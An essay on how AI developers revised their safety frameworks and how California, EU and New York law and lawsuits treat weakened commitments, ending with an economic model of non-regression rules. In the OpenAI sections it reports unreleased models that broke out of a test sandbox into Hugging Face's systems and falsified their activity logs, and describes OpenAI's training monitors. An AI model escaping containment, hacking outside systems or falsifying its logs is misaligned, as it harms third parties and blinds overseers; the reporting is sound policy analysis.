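Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it did not explain why it had dropped the figure for the speed of AI research. It may have had good reasons, since that speed is difficult to measure and a precise figure can give a false impression of accuracy. The same revision loosened some procedures. For example, a promise that a model's safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) "will be updated" became a statement that it "may be updated if deemed necessary".

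Version 3.1, in April 2026, partly reversed this trend by strengthening more existing commitments than it weakened. Google DeepMind therefore showed that a developer can tighten its framework without being legally required to, although it may also have had new AI laws in mind.

### Meta, Microsoft and Naver

Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, the largest expansion of any framework. Its changelog had only seven items, and Zhu's figures imply that Meta clearly announced just 15 of the additions. A company that wanted only to impress readers would have listed more of them, so at least some unannounced changes result from careless record-keeping.

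Meta was open about the most important way it weakened its framework. Under the old version, Meta would "not release the frontier AI externally" if a model posed a high risk. It may now release such a model if it has strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. The changelog lists this as a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because staff were also instructed to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the old framework, and Meta could presumably have released the model after that.

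Meta made an earlier, much less visible change in March 2025, when it replaced the file of its first framework with a new one under the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the best existing ones, but the replacement covered only those that exceed them. A company that always released models slightly behind its rivals' best could have avoided the second version entirely.

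In February 2026, Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve months. The reason it gave in its changelog was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft may have relaxed its own practice to match a legal minimum. The clauses in the EU's employment directives are meant to prevent this kind of lowering of standards.

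Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards, based on a system's context, use and impact. The new approach may suit its business better, since a sixfold increase could make one product dangerous but not another. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has missed a quarterly test than whether it has judged the context well.

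### xAI's unexplained changes

xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any revision, so others have to infer its reasons from the text and the dates. Two days after the revision of August 2025, it replaced the file with one that no longer named AISI, a government AI institute, among the organisations that had helped choose topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu judged this edit immaterial because it changed no promise.

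The next version appeared on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, which is probably not a coincidence. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonest answers with "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" and dropped its plan to add numerical limits based on other tests. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act, so xAI may have rewritten the document to satisfy European regulators. If so, legal duties led it to cover more risks but also to abandon its clearest numerical limit. Nobody outside the company can confirm this because xAI has not explained the change.

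### OpenAI's pauses and its unfinished rewrite

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually let this work resume under tighter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

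OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also begun to monitor far more of its training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

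The framework partly explains OpenAI's response. OpenAI had promised to protect models at the Critical threshold during development as well as at release, and it imposed its strictest security on Astra as soon as it suspected that the model had reached that level. But it had not promised a two-week pause, and the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have mattered at least as much as the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, so the rules for models in development had apparently not applied to the one that attacked Hugging Face. The break-in exposed this gap, and OpenAI acted before it could revise the framework.

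OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it published a description of its safeguards from training to release, but it does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by early December. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, is a separate document about complying with California's law and the EU's code.

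Until OpenAI publishes a new version of its framework, its most demanding promises are in blog posts, so anyone who later compares only the frameworks could mistake backsliding for improvement. For example, if the new framework required monitoring only for Critical models, it would be stronger than the 2025 text but weaker than what OpenAI announced in August.

A company could also weaken its framework without changing the text, by moving the people who carry out the tests. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

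The largest restrictions seem to have been easing by late October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable ones.

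The current policy did not clearly require any of this. It requires Anthropic to delay only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, and such evidence is hard to get while several companies release models of similar ability. Anthropic therefore held back voluntarily, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without committing to do so in advance.

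The training delay is weaker evidence than it might seem. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and six weeks may not be long enough to count. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it. Because the 14-day wait is an experiment outside the policy, the company could drop it without a board vote, a redline or a new version number.

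## What AI law and regulators have done about changed or broken frameworks

Since 2025, California, the European Union and New York have all made rules that require large developers to have a safety framework, follow it and explain important changes to it. None of them forbids a developer to weaken its framework. Regulators have made little visible use of the rules. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, the title of the complaint cited unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not the state's new law on frameworks.

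### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, whose text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

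The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't set how strict the approach must be. A company could apparently comply by requiring extra safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a pathogen, or by waiting until it can help a professional virologist do so.

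The duty to comply with their own frameworks is the biggest change for developers from the voluntary system. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test broke only its own policy, but now it also breaks the law. The duty also covers the framework's procedure for making changes. If the framework requires the board to approve each revision, an executive who rewrites it alone puts the company in breach. But the board can vote to remove that requirement, after which an executive can revise the framework alone.

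A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. Lowering a biology filter's required success rate from 99% to 95% would almost certainly count. Changing "will" to "may" in a paragraph about testing should count too, but a company might call that an edit for clarity.

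If a developer lowers its filter standard on 1 March, it has until the end of the month to publish the new text, so it could release a model with the weaker filter weeks before outsiders learn of the change. Its justification could be a single sentence saying that biologists complained the filter blocked ordinary research. No official has to accept that reason, and the law sets no test for it, so the duty to justify works more like a duty to disclose. The law doesn't require a list of changes either, and Zhu found no sign that developers disclosed more of them after it took effect.

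SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer has followed its framework. The ban could apply to some silent revisions. A developer that lowered its filter standard to 95% and announced that it had "strengthened its biological safeguards" would be taking a legal risk. A vaguer announcement, such as that it had "refined its processes", would be much harder for the attorney general to prove false. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

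The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't mention a court order to restore a deleted commitment. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general and sue an employer that punishes them for doing so, but the law gives them no right to sue over the framework itself.

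It is also unclear which document a company has to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their better-known safety policy. If only the compliance document counts, either company could weaken the better-known policy without changing its legal duties. The attorney general could argue that the law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls it. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could choose which of its promises were binding.

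### Europe and New York

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's model.

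| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate | At least once a year |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
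| Required quality | None stated | State of the art | None stated |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Act | Attorney general |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Forbids weakening | No | No | No |

The EU Code deals with silent revisions more directly than SB 53 does. A developer has to record how the framework changed as well as why, so a blog post giving only general reasons would not be enough. The AI Office also gets the unredacted text. But under the Code, developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore have a full account of a weakening that the public never sees.

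The requirement that a framework be state of the art comes closest to limiting what a developer may remove. The benchmark is the best current practice, not the developer's earlier version. If a developer lowered its filter standard from blocking 99% of attempts to 95% while its rivals' filters blocked 98%, the AI Office could object. If the rivals' filters blocked only 90%, it would have little basis to object. The benchmark could also fall if all the leading developers loosened their frameworks around the same time. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

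The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the requirements of New York's law and a similar Illinois law as stronger than California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually gives them 15 days, and it is setting up an office to oversee developers. New York's law adds little on frameworks. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of how they worded their frameworks. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves out this ban.

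### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without required safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project alleged that, at that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response.

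OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. But it also said it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

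The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The complaint about timing is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading was correct. OpenAI explained the rule in the same report in which it exempted the model, so outsiders could not tell whether this was an old interpretation or a new exception. If it was new, OpenAI had narrowed a commitment without editing the framework. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change, and OpenAI could argue that it had made no "modification" to justify.

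SB 53's good-faith exception would help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, but it does not cover failing to comply with a framework. If a court found that the framework plainly required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not be a defence. If the court found the text ambiguous, it would face a problem like the one in the Pacific Bell case, where the company benefited because a condition it had written was vague.

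The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it, with changes as needed. That summary is fair, so OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to its framework before the release.

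### Why the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A deputy director of that office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Two require a death or injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from a loss of control, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face involved no harm on that scale. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

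KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. That isn't obvious from the law's text. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have had to show that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

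The reporting rule is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so an incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still involve a broken promise about how a developer contains its models. But officials can hardly investigate a breach they don't know about. In this case the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI later let outside researchers investigate, on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

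### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, these assurances were misleading because OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times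 during testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

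A claim under the Unfair Competition Law could rest on a violation of SB 53, such as a developer's failure to follow its framework, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the older law if it breaks another statute. The older law also lets a court issue an injunction, which SB 53 does not mention.

The deception and nuisance claims would have different effects on a developer that weakens its promises. To prove deception, the state compares what a company said with what it did. Suppose a developer says that staff watch every dangerous test around the clock, but nobody watches on weekends. It can end the deception by hiring weekend staff or by announcing that it monitors tests only on weekdays. The announcement would not excuse the earlier statements, but it would make the company's future statements true.

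A nuisance claim is based on the danger, so if unmonitored tests endanger other people's computers, the developer cannot defend itself by saying it no longer promises to monitor its tests. The state does not need an earlier promise as a baseline, just as the EU did not need one in its labour dispute with South Korea. But the state must persuade a court that the testing endangers the public, which is easier after an attack.

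If California wins, the remedy could make it harder than SB 53 does for OpenAI to weaken its safety commitments later. A court might order OpenAI to monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI would then need the court's permission to drop the monitoring, even if it revised its framework. A settlement that a court adopted as its judgment could have the same effect. Either would protect only the measures it listed and bind only OpenAI.

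### Other suits over safety claims

Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety for users. The state brought claims under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, as well as claims of negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and others, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Florida accuses the company of falsely assuring users that its product was safe.

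Florida alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, that it collects data from minors without meaningful parental oversight, and that OpenAI played down its dangerous errors. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

The deception claims concern a product that people already use. Florida doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, which mainly covers much larger disasters, or that OpenAI once promised more. The suit shows that an attorney general may treat a company's general assurances about safety as statements it must be able to back up. A developer that weakened its framework while still advertising the same level of safety could face a similar claim.

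Private groups are also trying to use California's Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November. They argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they cannot reliably control. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under this law. If the groups meet that requirement, outsiders will have a way to sue that SB 53 does not give them.

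### What OpenAI promised in its restructuring

OpenAI made some unusual safety promises to the state governments of California and Delaware. Because it began as a nonprofit, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object when it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company. In September 2025 they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI was deployed safely, and that this "will be required and enforced" by their offices, according to MLex (2025).

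The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead the following month. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". California recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware recorded them in a statement that it did not object.

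The terms mostly concern who makes decisions and on what grounds. On safety and security questions, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps a Safety and Security Committee that reviews the company's safety practices. The committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and can attend meetings of the company's board, but is not a member of it.

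These terms allow OpenAI to change the Preparedness Framework. It could raise a capability threshold at any time, as long as its directors believed that the change served the mission. But the committee's power to stop a release does not depend on the threshold. If OpenAI rewrote its framework so that a new model no longer counted as High risk for biology, the committee could still insist on the safeguards that the old version would have required.

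The committee might not do so, because its members are OpenAI's own directors and nothing obliges them to treat the earlier framework as a minimum. The undertakings protect the committee much as Hungary's Constitutional Court protects environmental authorities. If OpenAI abolished the committee, the attorneys general would have a strong complaint. If the committee approved a much weaker framework, they would have to argue that it had neglected the mission, which is far harder to prove than that a number had been lowered.

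The attorneys general can enforce these terms, but the public cannot. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes the California agreement as binding. An attorney general has more influence before approving a restructuring than afterwards, and no other leading developer has needed such approval.

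### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after the governor had signed it. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet this definition. The request came in the final days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time.

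OpenAI's amendments would put one safeguard, monitoring, into the law, so no developer could remove it by revising its framework. They would not otherwise restrict revisions. OpenAI also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

The main proposal in Congress for much of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, along with criteria for when a change is material. Under the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate.

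This would fill two gaps in SB 53, which neither defines a material change nor lets anyone reject a poor framework. Developers could still weaken their promises. If the federal minimum for a biology filter were 90%, a developer that had promised 99% could drop to 90% and still meet it. The outside assessor might object, but only if it thought 90% was inadequate for that company.

Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. The evaluators who check developers' models would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI,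 a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on its wording, it could remove California's requirement that developers publish and justify changes to their frameworks. A federal law could therefore reduce legal protection even if no developer changed its own policy. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite this part of the draft, which it called "not precise enough".

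Senate negotiators were considering a similar trade in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. A coalition of advocacy groups responded with a letter, published by ARI (2026), that asked the Senate to let states go further than federal law and to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

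By early December, the House and Senate had stronger proposals before them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

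The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The government would set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers could use them. It could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities. A company could still delete a promise from its framework, but it would have to keep meeting the government's standard on the same subject. Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt dangerous work would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

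## Theory and evidence on whether a ban on weakening deters promises

If a developer can never loosen a safety promise, it has a good reason to promise less. New Zealand and Canada similarly warned that a non-regression clause in environmental law would lead states to set lower standards. A lawyer might advise an AI developer not to promise filters that stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The developer could instead promise to stop 90%, promise only "robust" filters, or make no promise.

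This is probably the most serious objection to an anti-regression rule for safety frameworks, but it applies more to some promises than to others. A simple model helps show which ones.

### A revisable promise and a locked one

Suppose a developer is considering the 99% promise. If customers, recruits and officials were certain that the company would keep it, their trust would be worth $100 million to the company. There is a 20% chance that the promise will later become a burden, perhaps because the filters block legitimate research or because a rival without them is winning customers. (All these numbers are invented.)

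If the developer can revise the promise, it will drop it as soon as it becomes a burden. Outsiders foresee this and treat the promise as 80% reliable, so their trust is worth only $80 million. If the promise is locked, the developer gets the full $100 million, but one time in five it must bear the cost of keeping its word. Call the value of full trust R, the chance of trouble p and the cost of keeping the promise in that case C. The promise is then worth this much to the developer:

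> Revisable promise = (1 − p) × R
>
> Locked promise = R − p × C

The developer does better with a locked promise than a revisable one whenever C is smaller than R. The chance of trouble, p, doesn't affect which is better, because it multiplies both losses: p × R for the revisable promise and p × C for the locked one.

The developer could also make a modest promise to stop 90% of attempts. This would earn trust worth only $40 million, but would have just a 5% chance of becoming a burden. The table shows what each promise is worth to the developer, in millions of dollars.

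| Cost of keeping the promise in bad times | Strict, revisable | Strict, locked | Modest, locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 90 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 500 | 80 | 0 | 15 |

At a cost of $50 million, the developer would choose the lock without any law. Clothing brands made a similar choice when they signed the Bangladesh Accord, because inspections they controlled no longer earned them much trust.

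At $200 million, the developer would rather stay free to revise its promise. But if the law banned weakening, the developer would still make the strict promise, because 60 is more than 30. The ban would make the promise more reliable but leave the developer worse off.

If the cost is $500 million, the objection is right. The developer would switch to the modest promise, and the public would lose a strict promise that had an 80% chance of lasting. With these numbers, the developer would switch once the cost passes $400 million and would promise nothing above $800 million.

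### Mistaken promises and inconvenient ones

So far the model treats all burdens alike, but they affect the public differently. Dropping the filters harms nobody if they block vaccine research and stop no weapons, but it makes people less safe if the filters work well and the burden is that customers leave for a rival.

Suppose the two problems are equally likely, and the law lets a developer revise a promise that has proved mistaken. If the cost is $500 million, the developer now has only a 10% chance of paying it, so the strict promise is worth $50 million to the developer. The modest promise is worth only $27.5 million, so the developer makes the strict one after all. Outsiders lose little, because the developer can only drop promises that weren't helping them.

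This depends on who decides that a promise was a mistake. If the developer decides, it can call any inconvenient promise mistaken, and the ban no longer constrains it. The Clean Water Act lets an agency relax some permits because of new information or technical mistakes, but a court can check whether the agency is right. A court would find it much harder to check whether a test for dangerous biology skills had given false alarms.

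### What happened to expired climate targets

The model also assumes that outsiders can tell when a promise is flimsy. Evidence from corporate climate targets suggests that they often can't. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) followed about 1,000 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% had stopped reporting on them.

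Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, press coverage or environmental ratings, and shareholders did not respond with more environmental proposals. Yet companies had gained better coverage and higher ratings when they announced the targets.

If AI developers can expect the same treatment, a revisable promise is worth the full $100 million to them instead of $80 million. A locked promise is worth only $90 million even when keeping it costs just $50 million, so no developer would choose to lock its promise. A ban would then deter some promises, but these would include promises that outsiders had trusted too much, and the public loses less when a company declines to make a promise it would have quietly dropped.

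The comparison with climate targets is imperfect, partly because the pandemic cut emissions in 2020, which probably helped some companies meet their targets. People also watch the leading AI developers more closely than they watch a typical manufacturer's emissions, and they noticed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Zhu found that developers failed to clearly announce most of their material changes, and many of those drew little notice. The climate evidence is therefore probably a better guide to a developer's minor commitments than to its famous ones.

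### Whether liability makes companies vaguer

Companies' earnings forecasts provide some evidence on how legal risk affects voluntary statements. US companies don't have to publish forecasts, but investors may sue over a misleading one. A company can forecast a profit of $2.10 a share, a range of $1.80 to $2.40, or simply "growth".

Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002), in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, compared managers' forecasts in the United States with those in Canada, where shareholders were much less likely to sue. Canadian managers forecast more often, more precisely and further ahead. This fits the objection well, though the two countries differ in other ways. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies gave less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

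Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied legal changes that made shareholder suits easier or harder. Companies issued more forecasts when the risk of a suit rose and fewer when it fell. A likely reason is that shareholders can also sue a company for hiding bad news, so an early warning offers some protection. Liability seems to discourage companies from making statements mainly when they face little legal risk for staying silent.

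SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a framework, but they can make it vague. Liability would therefore probably lead to vaguer frameworks there rather than fewer. xAI replaced a numerical limit with a general standard in June 2026, which fits this prediction. But Google DeepMind had dropped a number before the law took effect, so developers can also become vaguer without legal pressure.

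A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to set a measurable threshold for each danger. Developers could still choose a low number, but outsiders could see that it was low.

### Losing ground to rivals

The cost of keeping a promise depends heavily on what competitors do. If a developer delays a model for two months while it improves its filters, it loses two months of sales. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the developer may also lose customers permanently.

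Both leading American developers say they have faced this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, Amodei called six weeks a substantial loss because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

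These are the companies' own accounts, and both benefit from seeming willing to make sacrifices. But the problem is real. Acting alone may also achieve little, since forecasters expected Anthropic's delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

Suppose in the model that keeping the strict promise costs the developer $500 million if it acts alone, but only $50 million if every rival must use equally good filters. If the lock applied only to this developer, it would make the modest promise, but it would want the lock if the same rule applied to its rivals and they obeyed it.

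Competition can also reward careful companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practices.

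Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic must race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Another problem is that recruits reward a company for adopting a practice, as happened with the climate targets, but may never hear that the company later dropped it.

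### Proposals for shared rules

In the second half of 2026, the developers increasingly argued for rules that would apply to them all. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

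Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down.

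On 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI didn't say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

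Those omissions matter more than the choice of measure. A developer that holds back because it trusts its rivals to do the same needs a way to find out if they don't. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix the faults they find.

The only joint agreement so far has the same weakness. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports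 that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

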